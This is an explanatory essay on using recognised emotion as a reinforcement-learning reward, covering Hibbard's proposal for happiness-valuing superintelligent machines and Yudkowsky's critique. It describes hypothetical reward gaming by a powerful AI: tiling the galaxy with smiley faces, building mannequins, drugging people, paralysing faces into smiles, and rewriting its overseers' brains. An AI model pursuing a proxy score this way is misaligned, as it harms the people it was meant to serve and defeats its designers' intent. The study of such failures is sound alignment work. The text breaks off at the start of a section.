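# Learning human wellbeing from recognised emotion, and how optimising the signal fails

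## How recognised emotion can serve as a training signal

Emotion recognition is the use of software to estimate what a person seems to feel from their face, voice, writing or bodily signals. Most people who work on it intend it for therapy aids, social robots or health monitoring. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a much more ambitious use, in which machines more capable than people would work to increase the human happiness that such software recognises. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that these machines would produce whatever the software scores as happiness, whether or not anybody was happy. Understanding the dispute requires knowing how a recogniser scores a face and how a system learns from that score.

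### How a recogniser learns to score

An emotion recogniser is a trained model that takes a face, voice, posture, text or bodily signal and returns a score for an emotion such as happiness. People label examples, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its scores are close to the labels. The model can then score unlabelled examples.

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build a recogniser for emotion in faces. The team chose 40 emotions, and four psychology experts rated each of 2,500 portraits on all 40, from 0 for absent to 7 for the strongest. The team used these ratings to test the recogniser. They trained it first on 203,201 other portraits labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, and then on 19,999 for which experts had answered yes or no for a particular emotion. An existing vision network converts each image into a list of numbers,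 and 40 small networks, one for each emotion, turn that list into 40 scores. All the portraits came from image generators, so the labels can't be compared with what a real person felt.

A face recogniser can output something other than a named emotion. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review, lists recognisers that output valence and arousal (roughly, how pleasant a state is and how stirred up the person is), the movements of individual muscle groups, or the strength of an expression. Emotion recognition can also use posture along with the face. *AICA-Bench* (2026), a test of general image models, includes an instruction to describe the person's posture and facial expression before choosing an emotion.

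Emotion can be recognised from voices in much the same way. For *EmoNet-Voice* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues, 2025), two people with psychology degrees scored each clip 0, 1 or 2 for one named emotion, and a third checked the clips in which both had heard it. The recogniser builds on Whisper, a speech model, and again has one scoring network per emotion. But the team trained those networks to match scores from Gemini 2.0 Flash and kept the human scores for testing, so the recogniser largely imitates another one.

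For text, the input is only the words. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) collected nearly 100,000 snippets in 28 languages for *BRIGHTER*. Annotators ticked every emotion that applied and rated its strength from 0 to 3. An emotion counted as present if at least two annotators ticked it and its average rating was above 0.5. One snippet, which *Empaths at SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025) reproduces, ends "I'm so excited and grateful!" and is labelled joy and surprise at strength 3.

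Emotion can also be recognised from bodily signals. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, pooled 19 datasets of skin conductance and pulse, mostly from wristbands. *Emotion Recognition from Physiological Signals Using Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026) uses heart recordings from people watching emotional material, on the grounds that such signals are harder to control at will than behaviour. Some datasets of this kind take their labels from participants' own reports, and one takes them from an expert's annotations. Others assign labels by task, so a funny video clip yields one label and a stress test another, regardless of how the participant felt.

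Labels for faces, voices and texts typically come from onlookers. Muhammad and colleagues define perceived emotion as what most people think the speaker might have felt. A recogniser that reproduces such labels perfectly has learned to agree with onlookers, but its score doesn't measure how often onlookers are right about the feeling.

### One portrait, step by step

A current recogniser may involve no special training. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) ran eleven general models on the 2,500 EmoNet-Face portraits. Each model accepts an image together with a question, and one of them, Gemma-4-12B-it, has about 12 billion parameters.

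For each portrait, the model receives the image and the question "Does this face express X?", where X is one of the 40 emotions. The researchers begin the reply with "Answer:" and look at the probabilities the model assigns to the next word. They add up the probabilities of the various spellings of "yes" and divide by the total for "yes" and "no", which gives a number between 0 and 1. They then repeat the question for the other 39 emotions.

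For one portrait, Gemma scored gratitude at 0.763, relief at 0.066 and elation at 0.011. The four experts rated the same face 0, 2, 5 and 2 for gratitude, 7, 0, 0 and 3 for relief, and 0, 1, 4 and 4 for elation. The experts' ratings for gratitude and elation both average 2.25, while Gemma's raw scores for the two differ by a factor of about 70.

The raw scores are not directly comparable across emotions. An elation score of 0.011 is tiny, yet it is higher than the model's elation score on 84% of the portraits, while a gratitude score of 0.763 is higher than its gratitude score on 92%. Hallmen and colleagues therefore convert scores by rank, giving each portrait the level, from 0 to 7, found at the same rank in the experts' ratings. This brings the two emotions much closer together. Other recognisers also have problems of scale. The one from *EmoNet-Face* is meant to score from 0 to 7, but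 Hallmen and colleagues found that its outputs ranged from −9.21 to 9.83. Anyone who wants to reward a system according to a recogniser's output has to decide whether to use the raw or the converted scores.

Weighted kappa, the usual measure of agreement, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, and it penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On the five emotions where the experts agree best, agreement between two experts is 0.468. The eleven models average 0.553 against a single expert, so they match an expert better than a second expert does. The average of three experts reaches 0.563 against the fourth, and only one model significantly beats this three-expert panel. Over all 40 emotions, agreement between two experts is only 0.202, which shows how loose the labels are. These results are for generated portraits. On real photographs of posed expressions, reading the model's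 probabilities had only a small advantage over reading its written answer.

### Reward, policy and return

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding its actions rather than showing it the right ones. The system tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts towards actions that brought higher rewards. The rule it uses to choose actions is its policy, which formally gives the probability of each possible action in each situation.

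A system that cared only about the next reward would be shortsighted, so the usual aim is a sum over the future in which later rewards count for less. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, give it in the standard form:

$$G_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma\, r_{t+2} + \gamma^2 r_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{t+k+1}$$

$t$ is the present time step, $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the present action, and $k$ counts further steps into the future. The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma), a number from 0 up to, but usually not including, 1, sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. $G_t$ is the discounted return. Because outcomes are partly random, the system maximises the return it can expect on average.

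The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count, so changing it can change which behaviour training favours even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a household robot can either tell a joke, which brings a reward of 1 at once and nothing afterwards, or clear the gutters, which brings nothing at once and 0.5 at every step from then on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the joke is worth 1 and the gutters are worth 4.5, so training favours the gutters. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the joke is still worth 1 but the gutters are worth only 0.5, so training favours the joke.

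The formula doesn't restrict where $r$ comes from. Usually a programmer writes a function that computes it, such as one that counts points in a game. It can also come from a person pressing a button, or from an emotion recogniser.

### Putting the score in place of the reward

To join the two halves, let $x_{t+1}$ be what the sensors record of a person after the system has acted, and let $f$ be the recogniser. Then set

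$$r_{t+1} = f(x_{t+1})$$

and train as before. The system now shifts towards actions after which the recogniser returns high scores.

Researchers have built small versions of this. *Face valuing* (2016) used software that located 68 points on the user's face in each camera frame and kept the 23 on the eyebrows and mouth. From these, a learning agent picked up whether the user was pleased with it. The user was told to make simple, repeatable expressions that were easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues ran a larger study with 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam, who pressed keys for good and bad play to train a program on a version of the video game Mario. The team told some visitors that their faces would count as well, but only the keys did, because reading faces live in a busy museum was too hard. Afterwards the researchers fitted a model that predicted the keypresses from the recorded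 faces, and in simulation an agent could learn from those predictions alone. Visitors exaggerated their expressions if they believed that their faces counted, and this made the faces easier to read.

In both of these studies, people smile on purpose to signal "good move". Hibbard's idea instead requires the smile to be evidence of how the person is doing. Li and colleagues, in their survey of earlier work, describe a tutoring robot that comes closer to this. Its software measured the valence and engagement in preschool children's faces and combined them into the robot's reward. They also describe a chess companion for children whose reward was the change in the child's valence from before the robot's action to after it. If a child is cheerful all along, rewarding the change gives the robot nothing, while rewarding the level gives it a large reward.

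### From a good life to a number

A reward based on recognised emotion tracks human wellbeing, meaning how well a person's life goes for that person, only if five links hold, and each can break in ordinary ways. When the person's life goes well, they must feel happy and show it, a sensor must record what they show, the recogniser must score the recording, and the system must receive that score as its reward.

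1. From the life going well to feeling happy. A woman is in high spirits all afternoon because she has not yet opened the letter from the hospital.
2. From feeling happy to showing it. A man deep in a crossword is thoroughly content, and frowns. The polite smile at a host's third anecdote breaks the same link from the other side. (Concentration was among the emotions on which the *EmoNet-Face* raters agreed no better than chance.)
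3. From showing it to the sensor's record. Someone holds a photograph of a laughing friend up to the camera.
4. From the record to the score. A guest laughs until the tears run, and the recogniser returns a high score for sadness.
5. From the score to the reward. An engineer who is testing the connection types in a 7, and the system receives a reward for whatever it happened to do last.

Of everything along this chain, only the final number enters the return that training pushes up.

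The designers' target is to increase wellbeing. They use the recogniser's score as a proxy because it is measurable and usually goes together with wellbeing. According to Goodhart's law, that relationship may no longer hold once somebody optimises the score.

*A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*, from Unintended Consequences, traces the law to a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart on British monetary policy. The popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities. (Her "target" is the number people aim at, which here is the proxy.) *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the law with exams, where marks track knowledge until students want the marks badly enough to cheat. If the law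 holds for a system that trains on a proxy, the target will at first rise with the proxy, but past some point more training will make the target fall.

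## Hibbard's proposal for machines that value human happiness

Hibbard tied a powerful machine's reward to an indirect signal such as a smile because he thought the obvious alternative, giving the machine rules to obey, would fail. He set out the idea in *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a three-page column in the periodical *Computer Graphics*. The column condensed a book draft, *Götterdämmerung* (2001), which became the book *Super-Intelligent Machines* (2002). He expected intelligent machines within about a hundred years, and much more intelligent ones shortly after that. He kept revising the design until at least 2008, and added several of its safeguards in those later years.

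### Why he distrusted rules

A person can know about 200 other people well. Hibbard expected machine intelligence to develop in internet servers, in constant conversation with everybody, so a single machine might know billions of people and follow their dealings with one another in detail. In the conference paper *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines* (2002), he concluded that such a machine could manipulate society in ways people would never understand, which he considered the real threat.

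The best-known proposal for keeping robots safe is the three laws that Isaac Asimov wrote for a 1942 science fiction story. Under these laws, a robot may not injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two. But somebody has to decide what counts as harm. Surgeons cut people open to treat them, and a robot that never lets anyone come to harm might have to stop people from riding motorcycles.

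Lawyers argue endlessly over human laws for the same reason, and societies employ judges to settle the arguments. In the conference paper, Hibbard asks who would judge cases involving the machines. The laws are no safeguard if the machines judge their own cases, but the complexity of the cases would overwhelm human judges, since the machines are much more intelligent than people. In the column, Hibbard worries about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He also compares laws for robots with expert systems, which are programs that run on a fixed set of hand-written rules. In his view, expert systems had failed to produce intelligence because no fixed set of rules covers the real world.

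Hibbard's solution starts from the observation that judging is itself an intelligent behaviour. Minds learn such behaviour by reinforcement, and basic values, which in people are emotions, determine what gets reinforced. Whoever chooses a machine's basic values therefore shapes how it will judge every case, including those no legislator foresaw. In *The Technology of Mind and a New Social Contract*, Hibbard (2008) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's warning that a greater intelligence will always find a way around measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard answers that designers can choose the machine's motives, so they can build one that has no motive to get around the measures. That is a good reply if the designers manage to put the right motive in, though Yudkowsky would object that a learned score has loopholes too.

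### The design in steps

Hibbard chose love as the motive for the machines, meaning that they would want people to be happy and to prosper. The column describes the engineering in a few sentences.

Relatively simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Hibbard thought that this recogniser should not be difficult to build. The designers then "hard-wire" it into more complex machines, where it plays the role that hunger and the need for warmth play in people. Human happiness reinforces the actions of the complex machine that led to it, and unhappiness discourages the actions that caused it. In the 2001 version, the recogniser stops learning once it is hard-wired, and only the policy keeps changing. From 2004, Hibbard preferred a recogniser that never stops learning.

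The machine described so far responds only to happiness it can already see. If it persuades a town to plant trees, it may wait twenty years for the smiles, and by then it will have done many other things that might have caused them. Working out which action caused a later result is known as the temporal credit assignment problem. Hibbard's solution is for machines to learn to forecast human happiness, much as investors' programs learn to forecast share prices, and to use the forecast itself as a value. The machine can then receive its reward on the day the trees are planted, although that reward is only as accurate as the forecast.

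In the conference paper, Hibbard says that animal brains have a known mechanism for assigning credit when the delay between a stimulus and its reward is short and predictable. A simulator can make any delay short by running through an action and its consequences in immediate succession. For example, a chess player who thinks ten moves ahead can learn from an imagined defeat. Hibbard believed that consciousness evolved as a simulator of this kind, but that is speculation, and the design doesn't depend on it.

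In the column, Hibbard also proposes that machines learn to predict measures of the quality of life, such as health and wealth, and take those as values. This would help with the woman who is cheerful because she hasn't opened the letter from the hospital, since a health measure could reflect an illness that her face doesn't show. But Hibbard didn't say how to weigh health against expressed happiness, and he soon moved away from the idea. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) considers a complex formula for wellbeing but prefers to let each person express their own wellbeing in their happiness, because he thinks this best respects human freedom.

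Finally, the machine needs people to teach it most of what it knows. Hibbard expected a machine that values human happiness to be a good student, because it would want to please its teachers. They would also show it how to balance one person's interests against another's. He wanted the teachers to be sane and have good will towards others, and later suggested screening them the way people who control major weapons are screened.

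### Why happiness, and who would insist on it

One of Hibbard's two main reasons for choosing happiness over some loftier goal was political. Democracy is based on the idea that people are the best judges of their own interests, and so is a machine that responds to their happiness.

Hibbard's other reason was that a machine needs values before it can start learning. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (May 2003), he objected that the safety guidelines of the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, relied on words such as "good" and "valid" without defining them, which left any rich organisation free to define them to suit itself. In the mailing-list debate that followed, someone suggested that a machine should value universal altruism instead. Hibbard replied on 26 May that this goal exists only as a phrase, and that a machine has to learn a great deal before the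 phrase means anything to it. Its first values therefore have to be something its sensors can detect from the start. Happiness in a face or a voice meets that requirement, and he thought that current or near-future technology could recognise it.

This is a strong argument against starting from a bare phrase, at least for a machine that learns everything by reinforcement. But it doesn't show that the machine must keep its first values, since a designer could use a crude signal to start the learning and replace it once the machine understands language.

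Hibbard didn't expect companies and governments to choose this design themselves. He argued that companies would give their machines the value of profit and governments would choose military and political power, so the public would have to require the design through regulation. Yudkowsky challenged him to name one enforceable rule, and on 29 May Hibbard drafted one. It covered any artifact that learns, meaning that its responses to inputs change over time, and that can perform at least $N$ mathematical operations per second, with $N$ perhaps around $10^{15}$. Such a machine must have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value, as scored by an algorithm that experts in human behaviour have trained on faces, voices and body language. The rule allowed requests for exemptions for applications with no prospect of becoming intelligent. Hibbard also wanted human minds that move into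 machine brains to accept the same value.

### Safeguards on self-interest and time

Hibbard knew that a machine could pursue happiness in terrible ways, so he added conditions to the design, each meant to prevent a particular failure.

Hibbard argues in the column that the machine must have no values in its own interest, because people will not be able to follow its thoughts and so could not resolve a conflict between its interests and theirs. He applies this even to affection. Love usually includes wanting to be with the loved one, and a machine with that desire might force its company on people who would rather be alone. He therefore suggests rewarding the machine when people want to be with it, which gives it a reason to be good company but not to intrude.

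A machine designed to value human happiness will still develop some self-interest, because it will come to value accurate simulations if they help it serve people better. In 2002 Hibbard called such derived interests safe because they remain subordinate to human ones. By 2005 he was more concerned. Machines must value predictive accuracy for its own sake to learn their simulations at all, and a machine with that value might take resources from people to improve its predictions. Hibbard therefore adds the condition that a machine may expand its computing resources only when it predicts that doing so will produce a net gain in human happiness, though this still relies on the machine's own model.

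Hibbard, in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research* (2004), adds a condition on time. The machine must weight long-term happiness heavily, or it will learn to supply immediate pleasure at the cost of later misery. In the formula for the return, this means a discount factor $\gamma$ close to 1. Take a drug that brings a happiness score of 9 at the first step and −1 at every step afterwards. Its return is

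$$9 - (\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots) = 9 - \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

which comes to 8 when $\gamma = 0.5$ and −90 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The patient machine leaves the drug alone. It does so only because misery follows, though, and no choice of $\gamma$ would count against a drug that kept the score at 9 for good.

### Safeguards on whose happiness counts

In 2001 Hibbard warned against reducing the machine's values to a single number such as average human happiness. The average rises when unhappy people die, so a machine that maximises it might be rewarded for their deaths. He proposed modelling the machine's values on a mother's love for her children instead, because a mother values each child and puts her energy where it is needed.

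In the 2004 paper, Hibbard tries to give a formula for the machine's reward. He proposes weighting unhappiness much more heavily than happiness, so that the machine concentrates on people who are badly off. He also proposes that the reward keep counting people after they die, at the unhappiest value on the scale.

Suppose happiness is scored from −10 to 10, and a machine looks after three people who score 8, 6 and −7. It has time either to raise the second person's score by 3 points or the third's by 2. If it maximises the plain average, it helps the second person, who is already happy, because 3 is more than 2. If each point of unhappiness counts three times, helping the third person is worth 6, so the machine helps him instead, as the mother would.

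The same weighting makes his death more attractive. This is the machine's score for the three people in each case:

| How the machine scores them | Third person alive at −7 | Dead and left out | Dead and counted at −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.33 | 7.00 | 1.33 |
| Average with unhappiness counted three times | −2.33 | 7.00 | −5.33 |

If the count excludes the dead, his death raises the machine's score by 4.67 points under the plain average and 9.33 under the weighted one. Adding the extra weight without counting the dead therefore makes the problem worse. If the count includes the dead at −10, his death lowers the score by 1 point under the plain average and 3 under the weighted one.

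Hibbard wrote in 2008 that under this rule the machine will always treat death as something to avoid, but this holds only for people above the bottom of the scale. A person already at −10 counts the same alive or dead, so his death doesn't lower the machine's score, and it raises the score if his care takes time away from others. Hibbard had such people, whom he calls inconsolably unhappy, in mind when he explained the rule. Counting the dead at −11 would fix the problem, but it would also commit the machine to opposing every mercy killing, and Hibbard acknowledged that euthanasia is a matter for political debate.

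In the 2005 essay Hibbard proposes a stricter principle, that machines should maximise the happiness of the least happy people. The philosopher John Rawls had similarly argued that people who didn't know what position they would occupy in society would want to arrange it for the benefit of the worst off. Hibbard's principle also protects a minority from a majority that wants to oppress it. He noticed that an inconsolable person could then take up all of the machine's attention, but hoped that a superintelligence could console anybody.

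The dead are harder to handle because their score is fixed at −10. Once one person has died, the lowest score is −10 whatever the machine does, so a machine that considers only the lowest score has no reason to do anything. If it considers only the living, an unhappy person's death can again raise the lowest score. In the example, the third person's death raises it from −7 to 6. One solution is to compare the next lowest scores whenever the lowest are tied. The weighted average in the 2004 paper avoids the difficulty.

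### From a mother's smile to a model of happiness

All of these conditions still apply to a score for how people look and sound, which seems a thin basis for caring about anyone. Hibbard answered this objection on the mailing list in 2003 by saying that basic values are always thin and that learning makes them rich.

Hibbard wrote on 11 May that human babies love their mothers because of simple values about touch, warmth, milk, smiles and sounds. As a baby learns, it builds a model of its mother and her surroundings, which connects these simple values to a rich set of values about her. He expected the same in any truly intelligent machine. It would begin with simple measures of happiness and develop them into a model of what makes people happy over the long run. Because its values would remain linked to people's happiness, they would also change as human values change.

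Yudkowsky objected that drugs or mannequins would satisfy the machine. Hibbard replied on 30 May that an intelligent mind would equate happiness with a loving family life, enough food and shelter, exercise, freedom, meaningful work and friends, and unhappiness with abuse, loneliness, hunger, poor health and drug addiction. He added that the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moves him, and that although this signal is as simple as any, it has never made him think of drugging her or replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

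The first half of this is ordinary reinforcement learning. If people with friends smile more over the years, a machine that maximises smiles will learn to value and promote friendship without being programmed to.

Hibbard needs the machine to value things learned this way for themselves, as people can. A grown man whose mother once kept him warm now cares about her, and the warmth hardly matters any more, so he wouldn't replace her with another source of it. In the return formula, however, friendship is worth exactly the smiles that the machine predicts from it, so the machine will choose something else if that promises more smiles. Hibbard relies on the example of human beings, which does show that a mind can start by valuing milk and warmth and come to love.

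Milk and warmth alone may not explain what the baby learns. In his 2004 paper, Hibbard points out that evolution gave human brains prior biases about the world, which make their learning efficient, and that a machine's designers would have to supply such biases from their own knowledge. If some of those biases concern attachment to other people, a machine that starts from the baby's simple signals without them may not learn what the baby does.

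### What he left open

Hibbard never specified the learning algorithm. In 2008 he wrote that nobody yet knew how to design learning algorithms and simulation models adequate for intelligence, but that it was reasonable to discuss which values to give them. *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) describes reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. Hibbard dealt with the motives and asked only that the means be accurate and efficient. The proposal therefore did not depend on any particular technology, but this also meant that nobody could check the argument from the baby, because whether rich values grow out of simple ones, and whether they last, depends on how the machine learns.

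He also left open how to combine the happiness of many people. The column rejects a single number, but reinforcement learning as usually defined needs one, because the reward $r_{t+1}$ is a number. In a list of conditions posted to the mailing list by June 2006, Hibbard asks for a way of combining people's happiness, "such as by averaging", that doesn't reward a mere increase or decrease in their number. Averaging is consistent with the rest of the design, because the same list counts the dead at the most unhappy value, which removes his original complaint against averages.

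The choice of formula still matters a great deal. An average gives no reward for doubling a population in which everybody is just as happy as before, but it does reward adding anyone who is happier than the average. With the three people at 8, 6 and −7, adding a newcomer at 5 raises the average from 2.33 to 3. A plain sum can give the machine a reason to prevent births if the dead stay in the count. Suppose a person lives for 80 years at a happiness of 8 and then counts as −10 for ever. With one step per year and $\gamma = 0.99$, the life adds about 442 to the return and the death subtracts about 448. The balance is worse for any $\gamma$ closer to 1, so a machine that weights the long term as heavily as Hibbard wanted would have a reason to prevent births unless it could make lives much longer. Hibbard did expect people to live indefinitely. Any formula of this kind also makes sense only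 if a 6 for one person means the same as a 6 for another.

Hibbard regarded the details of a powerful machine's values as political issues that an educated and involved public should decide, and he didn't claim to have settled them himself.

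## The objection that the machine will value look-alikes

Yudkowsky answered Hibbard's draft regulation on the day it appeared, 29 May 2003. He wrote that a machine built to that rule would be satisfied by either "euphoride", an imaginary drug that makes people euphoric, or "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" that look and sound happy. In the passage that Hibbard quoted the next day, Yudkowsky added that the design would seem to work as long as the machine could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight if it tried.

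Three years later, in a survey of the risks from AI, Yudkowsky used Hibbard's 2001 column as his example of a technical failure, in which a program runs as written but doesn't do what its programmers expected. By then the mannequins had become smiley faces, and he asked whether a powerful machine with Hibbard's recogniser would cover the galaxy in molecule-sized pictures of them. Hibbard protested when he saw a draft, and the two argued by email in June 2006. In the draft of 31 August, Yudkowsky (2006) added a footnote pointing to Hibbard's reply. Yudkowsky (2008) published the survey as a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection from Oxford University Press. In August 2008 he also expanded the argument in an essay, *Magical Categories*.

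### Happy faces without happy people

The scenarios in these texts involve three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing about the others.

In the smiley-face scenario, the recogniser has learned a surface feature. Upturned mouths appeared with the label "happy" throughout training, so the recogniser gives them high scores, and a smiley face made of molecules scores as high as a delighted child. The fault is in how the recogniser turns sensor data into a score, and a better recogniser would remove it.

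Mannequins can fool even a much better recogniser. Yudkowsky remarks in *Magical Categories* that someone sorting artworks might find it obvious that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. A recogniser that classifies her as smiling is right about what a smile looks like, but it has given a high score to a replica, as it would if someone held a photograph of a laughing friend up to the camera. Sensors that check for warmth and a pulse would make replicas harder to build, but the machine would still be rewarded for building them.

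Now suppose the recogniser ignores every copy and scores only real human faces. The machine can then work on the faces. Yudkowsky grants Hibbard, for the sake of argument, a recogniser that agrees with him about every human expression. He still expects a superintelligent machine to "rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile, and start xeroxing". (The photocopying brings the replicas back in. The wiring is the new part.)

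In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) uses the term "perverse instantiation" for cases in which a machine achieves the goal its programmers specified in a way that violates what they intended. In his example, a machine given the goal of making us smile paralyses human facial muscles into constant beaming smiles. John Danaher, a legal scholar writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, explains why the goal sounds harmless. People's natural biases and filters lead them to picture a machine that tells funny jokes, but a machine without those filters may consider every other way of producing a smile. Katja Grace, in her reading-group notes *Superintelligence 12*, mentions one such way, acting on brain chemistry.

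A man on a euphoric drug does feel happy, so the recogniser is right about him, whereas a man whose face is paralysed in a smile may be miserable. Whether the drugged man's life can be going badly while he feels happy is a separate dispute about wellbeing. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay thought the smiley faces were among the worst examples he could have chosen, and suggested a drug in the water supply that leaves everyone profoundly content. The drug is a better example for most purposes, because the machine doesn't have to mistake anything for a face.

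Hibbard's rules for combining scores do little to prevent this. When Hibbard listed them in June 2006, Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard was rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky on averages and replicas. Suppose a machine kills all eight billion people, who from then on count as −10, and builds a quintillion ($10^{18}$) mannequins that score 10 each. The average falls short of 10 by less than a millionth of a point, even if unhappiness counts three times. Hibbard's stricter principle, under which the machine helps the least happy people first, does better because adding mannequins doesn't raise the lowest score. But such a machine can still raise that score by fixing the unhappiest people's faces into smiles.

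### Two rules that fit the same examples

Yudkowsky's most general argument concerns how a recogniser learns from labels. In his message to Hibbard of 12 June 2006, he imagines one that learns from fifteen items. The trainers label three smiles "plus" and label six dogs, three cats, two boats and a car "minus". The machine then grows into a superintelligence and meets eighteen unlabelled items. Some are of kinds it never saw in training: galaxies, smiley faces and nanofactories, which build things molecule by molecule.

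He then lists two ways of sorting the new items, one that the trainers would want and one that they wouldn't. Two simple rules would produce them. One rule gives a plus to a smiling human face, and the other gives a plus to anything with an upturned mouth below two eyes. (Assume that none of the dogs looks pleased.)

| Kind of item | Number in training | Number later | "A smiling human face" | "An upturned mouth below two eyes" |
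|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 3 | 2 | plus | plus |
| Dogs | 6 | 3 | minus | minus |
| Cats | 3 | 3 | minus | minus |
| Boats | 2 | 2 | minus | minus |
| Cars | 1 | 0 | minus | minus |
| Galaxies | 0 | 3 | minus | minus |
| Nanofactories | 0 | 2 | minus | minus |
| Smiley faces | 0 | 3 | minus | plus |

Both rules fit the trainers' labels on all fifteen training items. They also agree on fifteen of the eighteen later items, including all the galaxies and nanofactories, and differ only on the three smiley faces. Studying those eighteen items more closely won't reveal which rule the trainers meant, because that is a fact about the trainers, who tried to convey it through the training labels.

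More training examples can eliminate some wrong rules. In the 2006 version, the rule "any human face" also fits the training data, because every human face in it is smiling. *Magical Categories* replaces the dogs with frowns, which eliminates that rule. A trainer could also eliminate the rule about upturned mouths by adding smiley faces labelled minus. But a rule that accepts lifelike sculptures would survive unless the trainer thought to include sculptures. Yudkowsky calls the problem unpatchable for this reason, though not unsolvable.

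It is possible to count the rules that survive. Take pictures of only four pixels, each black or white. There are $2^4 = 16$ such pictures. A rule assigns plus or minus to each of them, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible rules. In general, if there are $N$ possible pictures and the trainers label $n$ different ones, the number of rules that fit every label is

$$2^{N-n}$$

After ten labels, $2^6 = 64$ rules are left. For each of the six unlabelled pictures, 32 of those rules give a plus and 32 give a minus, so the labels alone give no information about how to classify a new picture. Yudkowsky's own example uses black-and-white pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, for which $N$ is $2^{65{,}536}$, so no trainer could label more than a tiny fraction of them.

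A learning system overcomes this through its inductive bias, its tendency to prefer some rules to others before it has seen any data. For example, a learner that prefers simple rules will ignore most of the 64. Recognisers can score faces they have never seen, so their bias must work well on ordinary faces. The count shows that the outcome depends on the learner as well as the examples, and Hibbard had not specified a learner. It doesn't show whether the recognisers' bias would reject a smiley face.

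For some new cases, the trainers have no answer ready. Yudkowsky mentions Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine what to do about her. Nobody was on life support then, so the considerations that matter in her case did not affect who counted as living or dead. He thinks the boundary of "smile", as Hibbard uses the word, likewise depends on many human values that become relevant only in unusual cases. He uses the term "magical category" for a simple word that a designer expects to convey all these values to a machine without further help.

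### Discrimination and classification

Hibbard's main reply was that a machine clever enough to take over the galaxy could surely tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky agrees, but he distinguishes discrimination, which is telling two things apart, from classification, which is putting them in the same or different categories.

A program can easily tell two images apart by checking whether any pixel differs. By this test, even a poor recogniser can distinguish a smiley face from a woman's smile, but it can also distinguish two photographs of the same woman, which should go in the same category. Being able to tell images apart therefore doesn't determine how to classify them.

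In the discussion below his essay, Yudkowsky gave a harder case. A tiny smiley face looks different from a typical human smile, but so does the smile of a person with burns over half their face. A superintelligence would know that both are unusual. Hibbard wants it to count the burned person's smile and ignore the drawing, but knowing that both are unusual wouldn't make it do so. A deep understanding of the things themselves wouldn't either, because there are many deep ways to group them. Yudkowsky's example is an apple, which is a red thing, a biological artifact shaped by evolution and an economic resource.

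The distinction answers Hibbard's reply as he worded it, since he wrote of "discriminations that are trivial to current humans". Yudkowsky recommended that he say instead that a superintelligence would also classify as people do, because that wording makes clear that the claim is about matching human judgement. Someone then has to explain how the machine comes to match it.

### Why more computing power would not help

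Yudkowsky told Hibbard on 6 June 2006 that a network the size of a galaxy would have learned the same wrong rule as a small one. A learner uses computing power to find a rule that fits its labels. In the two-dataset example, both rules already fit the labels perfectly, so a larger network has no error left to reduce.

Yudkowsky's phrase "the same result" is too strong if he means it literally, because networks of different sizes can have different inductive biases, and a bigger one might learn a different rule. Computing power also lets a system learn from far more data, some of which might contain evidence of what people mean by happiness. But he assumes the training examples stay the same, and computing power alone adds no information about which rule the trainers had in mind.

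Yudkowsky disputes the common intuition that a truly intelligent machine would notice that its goal was absurd. He argues that the machine is its code, not a separate reader who could hand the code back to the programmers if it seemed wrong. If the recogniser gives smiley faces a high score and the machine judges plans only by that score, it will rate a galaxy full of smiley faces as an excellent plan.

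Yudkowsky thinks the plan looks stupid to us because we measure stupidity by distance from our own aims. When Hibbard searches for ways to make people smile, he ranks them by his own preferences and puts molecular smiley faces near the bottom. He then expects a superintelligence to do the same. Yudkowsky calls this anthropomorphic optimism and admits that he was drawn to the same way of thinking for some years.

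In the 2008 chapter, he allows that programmers might write code that takes their intentions into account. But they would have to design that ability, and the design could fail in a similar way. If they defined success as their own satisfaction with the code, a superintelligent machine might rewrite their brains until they were completely satisfied.

### Why the mistake would show up late

Programmers normally find errors by watching a system make them. Yudkowsky argues that this would fail here, because the machine's circumstances change as its power grows.

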